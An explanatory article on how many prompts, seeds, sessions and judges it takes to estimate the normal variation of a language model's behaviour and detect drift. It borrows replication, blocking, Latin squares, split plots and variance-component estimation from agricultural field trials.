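# How many prompts, seeds and settings it takes to measure the normal variation of an AI model's behaviour

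## What normal spread and drift mean for an AI model

A language model does not behave in exactly the same way each time someone uses it. Its *normal spread* is how much a measured behaviour score varies while the model itself stays the same. *Drift* is a change in the model's expected score, between two versions or two dates, that exceeds this spread. People look for drift because models change after release. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names and businesses fine-tune them (train them further) for special work, and that such a change can alter behaviour that has little to do with the reason for it.

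Suppose a company checks each month whether its model complies when the people who run it decide to stop or correct it. The company has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and sends each of the resulting 180 prompts twice. Another language model acts as the judge and marks each of the 360 replies as acceptable (1) or not (0). In March, 306 replies (85 percent) are acceptable, and in April, 288 (80 percent) are. The company needs to know whether this drop means the model has changed.

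The percentages are fictional, but the suite's design comes from Kaplan, who built two suites of 30 questions with six paraphrases each and took two replies to every prompt. An unchanged model would produce exactly 306 acceptable replies again only by luck, so whether 18 fewer indicate a decline depends on how much two measurements of an unchanged model usually differ.

### Where the variation comes from

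Seven things can change the score without any drift. The last column of the table shows how many different values of each the March reading covered.

| Source | What can differ | In the March reading |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Another author with the same aim would have written other questions | 30 |
| Paraphrases | The same question in other words can lead to another reply | 6 per question |
| Sampling seed | The software picks each piece of a reply partly at random | 2 replies per prompt |
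| Training seed | The random start and data order of the training run | 1 trained model |
| Setting | Temperature, system prompt, reasoning on or off, tools, provider, hardware | 1 |
| Session | The server and the time of the measurement | 1 |
| Judge | The person or model that scores the replies | 1 |

(Temperature is the number that controls how freely the software departs from the likeliest next word. A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator places before the conversation.)

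Four of these sources have a single value in March, so they are easy to forget because none of the variation among the 360 replies comes from them. If the April session ran on another server, and the server affects the results, its whole effect would be included in the five-point gap and would be indistinguishable from drift. Sampling more of one source also doesn't make up for sampling too little of another. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* observes that adding questions doesn't reduce disagreement between judges.

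The judge is a partial exception. A judge that is too strict by the same amount in March and April lowers both scores, and Kaplan argues that such biases cancel in the comparison as long as they stay the same. But if the judge is a language model, it can also change between the two months.

Training seeds matter only for some claims. If the company asks whether the model it runs in April behaves differently from the one it ran in March, a difference caused by the training seed still counts. But if it asks whether the new training data caused the difference, random variation between training runs is noise, and training one model per month gives a sample size of one for each month.

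### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

*Variance* is the average squared distance of a measurement from its mean. For a reply that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it equals p(1 − p), so in March a single reply has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score. Here it is 0.36, or 36 percentage points, so a single reply gives a very poor estimate of the model's average score.

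Statisticians prefer to do their bookkeeping in variances because independent sources add up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score in this way:

variance of one reply = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions exists because the model has a different long-run success rate on each question. The variance within a question exists because the model's reply can change when the same question is asked again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Each is a *variance component*. For example, suppose that wording makes no difference and that the long-run success rates of the 30 questions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then, of the total variance of 0.1275, 0.04 is between questions and 0.0875 is within them.

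The *standard error* of an average is the standard deviation that average would have if the entire measurement were repeated many times. For n independent measurements, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. The twelve replies to one question are not independent, because they share that question's difficulty, so Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit. The 30 question averages in the example have a standard deviation of almost 22 points, and dividing by √30 gives the March score a standard error of 4.0 points. Treating all 360 replies as independent would give 1.9 points, about half as much.

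### Replicates and factors

A *replicate* is a repeated measurement under the same conditions, and it is always a replicate with respect to a particular source of variation. The two replies to one prompt are replicates for the sampling seed. They can't show how behaviour varies between sessions, because both come from the same session. To replicate the session, the company would have to run the suite again on another day.

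A *factor* is a source of variation that takes distinct values, which statisticians call its *levels*. Two factors are *crossed* when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Questions and months are crossed here because the company asks all 30 questions in both months. A factor is *nested* when each of its levels occurs within only one level of another, as paraphrases are within questions. Meier, in *Nesting and Mixed Effects*, gives a way to recognise crossed factors: level 1 of one factor means the same thing at every level of the other. Question 7 is the same question in March and in April, whereas paraphrase 1 of question 7 and paraphrase 1 of question 8 share only a number. A fixed template, such as an instruction that the company places before all 30 questions, would be crossed with them. The distinction between crossed and nested factors matters most for judges. If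 one person scored March and another scored April, judges are nested in months, and no analysis can separate the effect of a stricter judge from that of a worse model.

Whether a factor is *fixed* or *random* depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A statistics lecture from UC Irvine gives the example of three laboratories that test for a disease. The laboratory is a fixed factor if only those three matter, and a random factor if they are a random sample of all such laboratories. For model testing, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions and wordings as random, since others might equally well have come up. He treats temperature and model as fixed, because testers choose them on purpose, and he compares temperature to a dose. Error from a random factor shrinks as testers add levels of it, so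 using more paraphrases reduces the error from wording. But testers can't learn how a model behaves at temperature 0 by collecting a thousand extra replies at temperature 0.7. Messing recommends averaging over several fixed levels or reporting how much the result depends on them.

### These 30 questions, or all questions like them

A score can estimate two different things. The *suite score* is the share of acceptable replies the model would give to these 30 questions if the company kept asking them forever. The *population score* is the share it would give across all the questions that these 30 stand for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

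The choice of questions is a source of error only for the population score. Suppose a model always replies acceptably to 24 of the 30 questions and never to the other six. It scores 80 percent every time, so the suite score has no error. But another 30 questions from the same source might include three questions the model fails, or ten, so the population score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points.

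With the less extreme components assumed for March, the two calculations come out as follows:

- Suite score: √(0.0875/360) = 1.6 points, for a 95 percent interval of about 82 to 88 percent.
- Population score: √(0.04/30 + 0.0875/360) = 4.0 points, for an interval of about 77 to 93 percent.

Treating the 360 replies as independent therefore gave an error of 1.9 points, which is too large for the suite score and less than half the correct error for the population score. More replies to the same questions would push the suite score's error towards zero, but the population score's error would never fall below 3.7 points, because the choice of 30 questions contributes that much by itself. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, notes that two models can as a result differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

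The right target depends on what the company will do with the answer. Sometimes only the specific questions matter, and Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. There is some case for using the suite score as an alarm in a monthly check, since a real change on any of the 30 questions is a sign that something happened to the model. A claim that the model has become less willing to accept correction *in general* needs the population score. The same choice applies to wording, where the company can measure behaviour on these six paraphrases or across all reasonable ways to put the question.

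Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise within questions, because this can increase the variance between them. In his example, the model's chance of success on a set of true/false questions at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance within questions falls to zero, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, and repeated replies can't average that out. The company would also be measuring a setting that its users may never encounter.

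### When the change is not the same for every question

Because the company asks the same questions in both months, their difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. This method, called pairing, has long been used in field trials. An *interaction* remains, meaning that the effect of one factor (the month) depends on the level of another (the question). A five-point fall in the average can mean that all 30 questions lost five points each, or that three lost 50 points each and the other 27 lost nothing.

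The suite score falls by five points whether all 30 questions lose the same amount or three questions account for the whole fall, but the fall in the population score is less certain in the second case. When every question loses the same amount, any other 30 would have shown the same fall. When three questions account for all of it, its size depends on how many such questions happened to be in the suite, which alone gives the five-point estimate a standard error of nearly three points.

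The company needs replicates, meaning more than one reply per question per month, to detect an interaction. If it collects only one and the reply goes from acceptable to unacceptable, the model's behaviour on that question may have changed, or the model may have had a 50 percent success rate on it all along. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that interaction can't be separated from chance when each combination has a single scored reply.

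### False alarms and missed changes

Any rule for declaring drift can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that the company declares drift when the model is unchanged. *Power* is the probability that it declares drift when a true change of a stated size has occurred. Analysts conventionally set the false alarm rate at 5 percent, which in a two-sided test means declaring drift when the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They usually aim for 80 percent power. The smallest true change that a design can detect with that power is its *minimum detectable change*.

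Statistical power tends to be lower than people expect. If the model's true decline is exactly as large as the threshold, the measured difference falls short of the threshold about half the time, and the company misses the decline. A report of "no change" from such a suite is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

A *null test* checks the false alarm rate by comparing an unchanged model with itself. The true difference is zero, so the tester can see how large the measured differences are without any real change, and how often the rule wrongly declares drift. Kaplan does this with the two replies to each prompt. The test covers only the sources of variation that differ between the two halves of the comparison. For example, two replies from one session can show how much the sampling seed matters, but not the effect of starting a new session.

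### Estimating a mean and estimating a spread

To judge the April score, the company needs to know the means for March and April, and how much such means vary when nothing has changed. How well it can estimate the spread between sessions depends on the number of sessions, and all 360 replies from March provide only one value for this estimate.

A few values can give a usable estimate of the mean but a very imprecise estimate of the spread. Suppose the company runs the unchanged model in three sessions and gets 83, 85 and 87 percent. If sessions vary according to a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the mean runs from 80 to 90 percent, which is usable. The estimated standard deviation is 2 points, but its interval runs from about 1 point to more than 12. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports the same difficulty with the instructions that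 testers give to a judge. It finds that three phrasings of an instruction give only an imprecise estimate of the variance due to phrasing, and that repeating one phrasing many times measures only the sampling noise. Wang warns that, even for sampling noise, running the suite a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores can be quite inaccurate, and that using the results on each question improves the estimate substantially.

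A wrong estimate of the spread leads to wrong decisions about whether a model has changed. An analyst who underestimates the standard error by half will set the threshold half as high as it should be, which raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 33 percent. In the example with three sessions, a five-point gap between two single sessions would be rare if the standard deviation were 1 point, because it would be more than three times the standard deviation of such gaps. If the standard deviation were 12 points, a gap of that size would appear in most months even if the model had not changed.

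## What field trials worked out about replication and blocking

Agricultural researchers faced the same problem as the company long before language models existed. Two plots of the same wheat with the same fertiliser yield different amounts, so a heavier crop from a new variety may only reflect better soil. From about 1910, researchers developed ways to measure this normal variation and keep most of it out of their comparisons. Their designs can be applied to AI models by treating versions or settings as the crop varieties, and questions, sessions or judges as the patches of land.

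### Uniformity trials

In a *uniformity trial*, researchers grow one crop over a whole field, treat it all the same way and harvest it in many small plots. It is the field version of a null test, because every difference between the plots is normal variation.

Early estimates of that spread disagreed. *The Interpretation of Experimental Results* (Wood and Stratton, 1910) put the probable error of field experiments at about 5 percent of the crop. (Half of all measurements fall within one probable error of the true value, so a probable error is about two-thirds of a standard deviation.) *The Experimental Error of Field Trials* (Mercer and Hall, 1911) gave about 10 percent for a single plot at Rothamsted, an English research station.

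Mercer and Hall chose an acre of wheat and an acre of mangolds, a root crop for cattle, that both looked uniform. They harvested the wheat in 500 plots and the mangolds in 200. The mangold plots yielded between 267 and 384 pounds of roots each, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percent of the mean. They then combined neighbouring plots on paper into larger ones to see how quickly the spread fell. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the 6.2 percent.

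| Neighbouring plots combined | Standard deviation, % of mean | If plots were independent | Number of independent plots worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Twenty neighbouring plots were worth only about four independent ones because neighbours share much of their soil. In 1938 H. Fairfield Smith described this pattern with a formula:

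variance of the average of x neighbouring plots = variance of one plot / x^b

The exponent b is 1 when neighbouring plots are independent and 0 when they are identical. Smith fitted b to a wheat trial and found that most of 39 other published uniformity trials followed the same law. For the mangolds, b is a little under 0.5, so halving the variance would take more than four times as many neighbouring plots.

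Combining scattered plots reduces error much more than combining neighbouring plots with the same total area. In Mercer and Hall's mangold field, the standard deviation was about 2.7 percent for four plots from different parts of the field and 4.5 percent for four neighbours.

Replies to the same question are correlated, as the yields of neighbouring plots are, because they share that question's difficulty. Soil changes gradually, so a larger patch takes in different soil, whereas every further reply to a question has the same difficulty. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between questions, then n replies to one question estimate the population score as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent replies. In the March example, ρ is 0.04/0.1275, or 0.31. The twelve replies to a question are therefore worth 2.7 independent ones, whereas one reply to each of twelve questions would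 be worth twelve. Even a million replies to one question would be worth only 3.2.

The two halves of each field also differed. In the wheat field, the western half yielded 8.3 percent more than the eastern half. Someone who sowed a different variety on each half would have found a large advantage for the western one, even if the two were equally productive. The company takes the same risk when it tests the March model in one session and the April model in another.

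A statistician who published as "Student" helped Mercer and Hall with the analysis and wrote an appendix to their paper. In it, he warned that no plot size has a fixed error, because the error changes with the crop and the conditions, and he advised experimenters to estimate it from the experiment itself. The same caution applies to a company that uses an estimate of a model's normal variation taken from another model or another set of questions.

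### Replication, randomisation and blocking

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted, drew on this experience to form three principles for arranging a trial. He recalled that experimenters had tended to confuse making a comparison precise with knowing how precise it is. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was his first attempt to explain how to do both.

*Replication* reduces the error and also provides an estimate of it (Fisher, 1932, *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*). With one plot per variety, nobody can tell whether a higher yield comes from the variety or the plot. With one session per month, the company likewise can't tell whether a difference comes from the month or the session.

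*Randomisation* makes the estimate of error trustworthy. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, demonstrated this with 20 strips from one of Mercer and Hall's mangold trials. He shuffled 20 cards to assign five imaginary treatments to the strips, four strips each. The treatments had no effect, so he could compare the error an analyst would estimate with the true error. For a single strip, the estimate was 124.1 and the true value, calculated from the sum of squares he reports, was 123.5.

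He also considered a regular order, in which the treatments run from A to E, then back from E to A, and so on. Fertility changed steadily along these strips, so this order would have produced smaller errors than the random one, but the analyst could not have reliably known that the errors were smaller. A regular order can also coincide with a regular pattern in the soil, and then the error estimate is wrong by an unknown amount. The equivalent for a model would be to send every prompt to the old version in the morning and to the new version in the afternoon, when the servers may be busier. Shuffling the two versions' prompts into one random sequence spreads any effect of the time of day over both.

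*Blocking*, which Fisher also called local control, removes variation that the experimenter knows about beforehand. The experimenter divides the land into blocks of neighbouring plots and puts every treatment once in each block, in random order. When Fisher grouped the same 20 strips into four blocks of five, the error variance fell to about 55 percent of its earlier value.

Some people had argued against large trials on the ground that more land means more varied soil. Fisher replied that differences between blocks don't affect the comparison, since every treatment occurs in every block, and only the variation within blocks counts. A suite can therefore mix easy and hard questions without making the comparison between versions less precise, as long as every version gets every question. (A question that all versions always pass still adds no information about which is better.)

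### A block analysis worked through

Suppose the company tests three versions of its model on four questions and scores each version from 0 to 100 on each question. The questions are the blocks.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Question mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90 | 92 | 85 | 89.0 |
| Question 2 | 70 | 74 | 66 | 70.0 |
| Question 3 | 80 | 81 | 76 | 79.0 |
| Question 4 | 60 | 65 | 53 | 59.3 |
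| Version mean | 75.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 |

*Analysis of variance*, which Fisher developed for such data, splits the total variation into parts. Each part starts as a *sum of squares*, the sum of squared distances from a mean:

- Versions: take each version mean's distance from the overall mean of 74.33, square it, add the three squares and multiply by 4, because each version has four scores. The distances are 0.67, 3.67 and −4.33, which gives 130.7.
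- Questions: do the same with the question means and multiply by 3. The distances are 14.67, −4.33, 4.67 and −15.00, which gives 1442.0.
- Residual: this is what the version and question averages leave unexplained. Version C is 4.33 points below average and question 4 averages 59.33, so the expected score for C on question 4 is 55. The actual score is 53, which leaves a residual of −2. The squares of all twelve residuals add up to 14.0.

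The analyst next divides each sum of squares by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of values that can vary independently, to get the *mean square*. Three version means have two degrees of freedom, because two of them and the overall mean determine the third.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 130.7 | 2 | 65.3 |
| Questions | 1442.0 | 3 | 480.7 |
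| Residual | 14.0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Total | 1586.7 | 11 | |

If the versions were the same, the mean squares for versions and residual would estimate the same noise, and their ratio, F, would usually be near 1. Here F is 65.3/2.33 = 28.0. With these degrees of freedom, identical versions would produce an F above 5.14 in only 5 percent of trials and an F of 28 or more in fewer than one in a thousand.

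If an analyst ignores the blocks in the same twelve scores, the differences between questions are counted in the residual, which becomes (1442.0 + 14.0)/9 = 161.8, and F drops to 0.40. Identical versions would give a larger F about two times in three. The standard error of the difference between two versions rises from 1.1 points to 9.0, so even the eight-point gap between B and C would look like noise. This is why Fisher insisted in 1932 that the computation has to match the arrangement in the field. A team can use a blocked design and still lose the benefit by comparing two averages with an ordinary unpaired test.

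If each version had its own questions, the error variance in this example would be 161.8 instead of 2.33, or 69 times as large, so each version would need about 277 questions to match the precision of four shared ones. The advantage is this large only because the questions differ greatly in difficulty and the versions differ by nearly the same amount on each. Blocking also reduces the residual degrees of freedom from nine to six, which makes the threshold for F a little higher. If the questions hardly differed in difficulty, blocking would lose those three degrees of freedom without improving precision.

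With only one score per version and question, the residual includes both chance and interaction. It is therefore the right measure of error for the population score, but it overstates the error in the suite score if much of the residual is interaction.

### A before-and-after comparison is a block of two

When there are only two versions, each block is a pair of scores. Suppose A is last month's model and C is this month's. The drops on the four questions are 5, 4, 4 and 7 points, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Dividing the standard deviation by √4 gives a standard error of 0.71, so the mean drop is 7.07 standard errors from zero. This paired test is equivalent to a block analysis of the same eight scores, which gives F = 50, the square of 7.07.

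If the company treated the two months as separate samples, the standard error would be 9.4 points and the same drop would be about half a standard error. The general formula shows where the gain comes from. When scores in both months have variance σ² across questions, and the correlation between the months is r, the variance of the mean difference over n questions is

2σ²(1 − r)/n

Without pairing, the variance of the difference between two means is 2σ²/n. The correlation in the example is above 0.99, which is unrealistic for single replies scored 0 or 1, because random variation in each reply lowers the correlation. Averaging several replies per question raises it.

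Student had already used pairing on the 1910 fields. He compared each plot with the one beside it instead of comparing overall averages. He calculated that a trial of two mangold varieties could then reach the same accuracy with less than two-thirds of the land, and a wheat trial with less than half.

Pairing by question does not remove any effect of the session from the company's monthly comparison. If the March version is still available in April, the company can run both versions in the April session, in random order and with the same judge. This makes the session a block too. Comparing the March version's new scores with those recorded a month earlier also provides a null test across sessions, because the model version is the same.

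### Latin squares and rotating judges

A *Latin square* blocks in two directions. Fisher arranged five treatments on a grid of 25 mangold plots so that each treatment appeared once in every row and once in every column. Differences between rows and between columns cancelled out of the comparison, and the error variance fell by more than half.

For models, the rows could be sessions and the columns judges. With three versions, three sessions and three judges, a complete crossing takes 27 combinations, whereas the square takes nine:

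| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | A | B | C |
| Session 2 | B | C | A |
| Session 3 | C | A | B |

Each version appears once in every session and once with every judge, so a slow server or a strict judge affects all three equally. The saving depends on assuming that the effects add up. If judge 2 is strict only with version B, the experimenter can't tell that from a weakness in B. A small square also gives an imprecise estimate of its own error, since this one leaves only two degrees of freedom for the residual. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, remarks that even the six degrees of freedom in a square of four treatments had long seemed too few, so experimenters who use small squares do better to repeat them.

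Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, apply rotation to language models that act as judges. They assume a fixed panel in which each judge scores above or below the panel's average by a constant offset, and they compare ways of allocating the same number of judge calls. In their method, judge 1 scores the first reply, judge 2 the second, and so on around the panel, so every judge scores an equal share and the offsets add up to zero.

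Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, with five models that also served as the judges. In the table, R is the variance between replies, J the variance of the judges' offsets, and E the residual. There are five judge calls per question, or 400 in all. The third column uses their variance estimates for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B (R = 0.27, J = 0.95, E = 1.49). It leaves out the variance between questions, which is the same for every method. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice when they repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data.

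| How judges score the replies | Variance of the score | For Qwen | Wrong top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | J + (R + E)/400 | 0.95 | 51% |
| A random judge for each reply | (R + J + E)/400 | 0.0067 | 33% |
| All five judges for each reply | (5R + E)/400 | 0.0070 | 27% |
| Judges take turns | (R + E)/400 | 0.0044 | 20% |

With a single judge, adding questions or replies doesn't reduce J, because J isn't divided by the number of either. Having all five judges score each reply removes their offsets, but the same budget then covers only one reply per question. If the judges take turns instead, each scoring one of the five replies to a question, the offsets are still removed and all five replies are kept.

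For a drift check, the value of rotation is less obvious, because the offset of an unchanged judge cancels between the two months. But on MT-Bench, judges were stricter with some models than with others, and not always the same ones. Qwen gave both itself and Gemini 3 Flash 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. A company would face this interaction between judge and model if a new version began to write in a style that its one judge scored more generously. Rotation averages such differences over the panel. It can't correct a bias that all the judges share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and five judges are a small panel to generalise from.

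### When a block is too small for every treatment

Some natural blocks are too small to hold all the treatments. Yates mentions identical twins, who form blocks of two, and a virus experiment in which each young plant had only five suitable leaves. He proposed the name *incomplete randomized blocks* for designs that spread the treatments over such blocks. In the balanced form, every pair of treatments appears together in the same number of blocks.

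Suppose a company wants to compare four versions but can load only two in one session. Six sessions cover every pair: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Raw averages would be misleading because each version was in a different set of sessions, so the analyst compares versions within each session and combines the results. The AB session gives a direct estimate of the difference between A and B. Subtracting the difference between B and C from the difference between A and C gives a second estimate, and the same calculation with D in place of C gives a third.

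If each measurement has variance σ² within a session, the direct comparison has variance 2σ² and each indirect one has 4σ². Weighting them by precision gives a combined variance of σ². Three sessions that each held all four versions would also need twelve measurements, but would reduce the variance to two-thirds of σ². The incomplete design is less precise for the same within-session noise, but it is useful when large sessions are impossible or when noise grows a lot as a session gets longer. The same reasoning applies to rankings from pairwise votes, because a judge who compares two replies side by side also works in blocks of two.

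### Settings that are costly to change

Yates argued that experimenters should study several factors together, in all combinations, in what is called a *factorial design*. In his example, a researcher spends three years testing fertilisers on one variety of a crop, and then a colleague finds that another variety is better. Nobody knows whether the fertiliser results hold for the new variety. A company has the same problem if it tunes its system prompt on a model version it is about to replace. In a factorial design, each plot also serves several comparisons at once, so the extra information takes little extra work. Yates quotes Fisher's 1926 remark that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" instead of one question at a time.

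The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, but experimenters can run a chosen fraction of them (a fractional factorial design). Some factors are also hard to change on a small plot. In a *split-plot* design, the experimenter assigns such a factor to large *whole plots*, then divides each whole plot into *subplots* for the factor that is easy to change.

Yates's example is a trial of three varieties of oats and four amounts of nitrogen. Each of six blocks had three whole plots, one per variety, and each whole plot had four subplots, one per amount of nitrogen. That makes 72 subplots but only 18 whole plots. The two factors need separate error terms:

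- Nitrogen varies within whole plots, so its comparisons are between close neighbours. The error mean square is 177.1, with 45 degrees of freedom.
- Varieties differ between whole plots, and the error mean square there is 601.3, with 10 degrees of freedom.

The mean square for varieties is 893.2, so F is 893.2/601.3 = 1.5. If the varieties were identical, F would be at least that large about 27 percent of the time. An analyst who treated the 72 subplots as independent plots would get a pooled error of 254.2 and an F of 3.5. Identical varieties would give an F that large less than 4 percent of the time, so the analyst would report a difference between varieties that the trial doesn't support.

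In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake *pseudoreplication*. It means treating repeated measurements of one treated unit as independent replicates of the treatment. The mistake is easy to make with language models because adding prompts is easier than adding machines or training runs. If a company wants to know whether different hardware changes its model's behaviour, each hardware installation is a whole plot and the prompts are subplots. If it runs a thousand prompts on one machine of each type, it has still tested only one machine of each type. The same applies to comparing training methods, where each training run is a whole plot.

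In the monthly check, the whole plot is the session. Suppose session averages have a standard deviation of 2 points from causes other than the replies themselves, and take the variance of 0.0875 within questions assumed for March. The standard error of the change in the suite score between the two months then depends on how the company spends its replies:

- One session a month with 360 replies: 3.6 points.
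- One session a month with 1,440 replies: 3.0 points.
- Four sessions a month with 90 replies each: 2.6 points.

Spreading the original 360 replies over four sessions helps more than collecting four times as many in one session, provided the whole suite gets equal coverage in both months. It also lets the company estimate how much sessions vary.

Yates calculated that randomising all twelve combinations of variety and nitrogen within each block would have given 2.37 times as much information about the varieties as the split-plot design did, and 0.70 times as much about nitrogen. He did not recommend split plots for their own sake. If switching a setting takes no effort, as with a model's temperature, there is little reason to run all the prompts at one value before moving to the next.

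### Trials over places and years

Even a perfect trial covers one field in one season. Mercer and Hall pointed out that phosphate fertiliser raises yields more in wet years than in dry ones, and that some varieties suit heavy soil. Plant breeders therefore repeat trials at several places and over several years. If p is the number of places, y the number of years and r the number of plots per variety in each trial, the variance of a variety's average, for the purpose of comparing it with other varieties, is

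σ²(variety × place)/p + σ²(variety × year)/y + σ²(variety × place × year)/(py) + σ²(plot)/(pyr)

The difference between two varieties has twice this variance. The average effect of good soil or a wet summer cancels out of the difference, because all the varieties share it, as they share a block. What remains is interaction, meaning that the differences between varieties change with place and year.

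Extra plots in each trial reduce only the last term, and that term depends only on the total number of plots. Any plots moved from existing places to new ones therefore leave it unchanged and reduce the terms for places. Suppose the four variances are 9, 4, 4 and 48, and a breeder has 24 plots per variety over two years:

| Places | Plots per place and year | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
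| 2 | 6 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

In 1951, Sprague and Federer concluded from maize yield trials that, with a fixed number of plots, breeders do better to use more places and years and fewer replicates at each. A new place usually costs more than another plot at an existing one, so the best number of places is smaller than the formula alone gives.

For a model, the places might be the products that use it, the years dates of measurement, and the plots replies. A company that wants to know whether a new version is better in general would then test it in many products, with few replies in each. Analysts rarely get equal numbers of observations everywhere, and they usually estimate the variances by restricted maximum likelihood.

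Averaging over places is not always sensible. Mercer and Hall imagine a variety that yields 130 on heavy soil and 70 on light soil, and they object to reporting its average of 100 because farmers know what soil they have. They accept averages over seasons because nobody knows next year's weather. For an AI model, temperature and system prompt are fixed factors, like soil, while the load on a provider's servers is a random factor, like the weather.

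### Where a model differs from a field

Fisher noted that a field experiment can't in practice be repeated under identical soil and weather. A farmer can't resow a plot in the same season to see what else it might have yielded, so the variation within a single cell of the design is always mixed up with differences between plots. Someone testing a model can measure that variation separately by sending the same prompt a hundred times, each in a new conversation, so that no reply affects the next.

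Blocking also works better for models than for fields, because two versions of a model can receive exactly the same question, while neighbouring plots only have similar soil. Mercer and Hall found that a plot with an above-average yield one year was as likely as not to be below average the next. A hard question, by contrast, tends to stay hard for similar models, so testers can use past results to choose questions.

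The comparison with a field is closer for sessions, because the company can't rerun its suite on the servers as they were on a past day in March. Once a provider withdraws an old version, nobody outside the provider can run it alongside the new one.

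## How variance components are estimated, and how precisely

The examples so far have assumed that the variance components are known. In practice, a company has to estimate them from its model's replies, and the estimates can be far off even when the average score is precise.

### From mean squares to components

The usual model for repeated replies to a set of questions is

score of reply j to question i = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

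Here μ is the population score, aᵢ is the difference between question i's long-run average and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the chance deviation of a single reply from that average. The analyst assumes that the questions are a random sample and that the aᵢ and eᵢⱼ are all independent. The variance of the aᵢ is the question component, and the variance of the eᵢⱼ is the reply component.

Suppose the company asks 30 questions and collects five replies to each. It can calculate two mean squares from the 150 scores:

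- Within questions: take the variance of the five replies to each question and average it over the 30 questions. Here this gives 0.08, which estimates the reply component directly.
- Between questions: take the variance of the 30 question averages and multiply it by 5. The averages here have a variance of 0.04, so the mean square is 0.20.

An average of five replies still contains some luck, so its variance is the question component plus one-fifth of the reply component. Multiplying by 5 shows what the mean square between questions estimates:

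reply component + 5 × question component

Subtracting the mean square within questions from the mean square between questions, then dividing by the 5 replies per question, gives a question component of (0.20 − 0.08)/5 = 0.024. The questions' long-run success rates therefore have an estimated standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 20 points for the raw averages. With two replies per question, the raw averages would have spread even more. Wang prefers to report components because they don't depend on how many replies the tester collected.

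In this example the question component is 23 percent of the total variance of 0.104. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applied the same statistical model to repeated runs of a coding benchmark and found much higher shares, from 59 to 95 percent depending on the AI model.

More layers need more subtractions. Zhu and colleagues had K judges score each of m replies per question. Each of their mean squares contains everything in the one above it, plus one new component:

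| Mean square | What it estimates | For Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | E | 1.49 |
| Replies | E + K × (reply component) | 2.82 |
| Questions | E + K × (reply component) + mK × (question component) | 79 |

The last column is calculated from the published components, with five judges and ten replies. Subtracting the first line from the second and dividing by 5 gives a reply component of 0.27, and subtracting the second from the third and dividing by 50 gives a question component of 1.53. These calculations don't require normal distributions, and normality matters only for assessing how accurate the components are.

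### Negative estimates

A variance component is estimated from the difference between two mean squares, so the estimate can be negative even though a variance can't be. If the 30 questions were all equally hard, both mean squares would estimate the same number, and the one between questions would be smaller slightly more than half the time, giving a negative estimate. Even with a true question component of 0.008, a standard deviation of nine points, about one such experiment in ten would produce a negative estimate.

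Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Zhu and colleagues did so for the reply components of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, and note that the zeros mean only that replies varied little compared with the residual noise. This truncation makes the estimates too high on average, because it removes errors in one direction only. If the questions in the example were equally hard, the raw estimates would average zero, but the truncated ones would average about 0.002, which corresponds to a standard deviation of more than four points.

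Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variance of 350,000 scores that nine language-model judges gave to 42 systems (14 models in three prompt configurations each). Anand sets negative components to zero when reporting shares of the variance, but keeps the raw values when adding components into an error variance, so that the sum stays unbiased. Anand presents keeping the raw values as a guard against flattering results, although a negative component makes the error variance smaller than a zero would.

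Zero estimates are probably most harmful for sessions, because a company may conclude that it needs only one session per month. Suppose session averages vary by 2 points beyond the chance variation in their 360 replies, and the company runs three sessions. With the reply variance assumed for March, it would estimate the session component as zero or negative 31 percent of the time.

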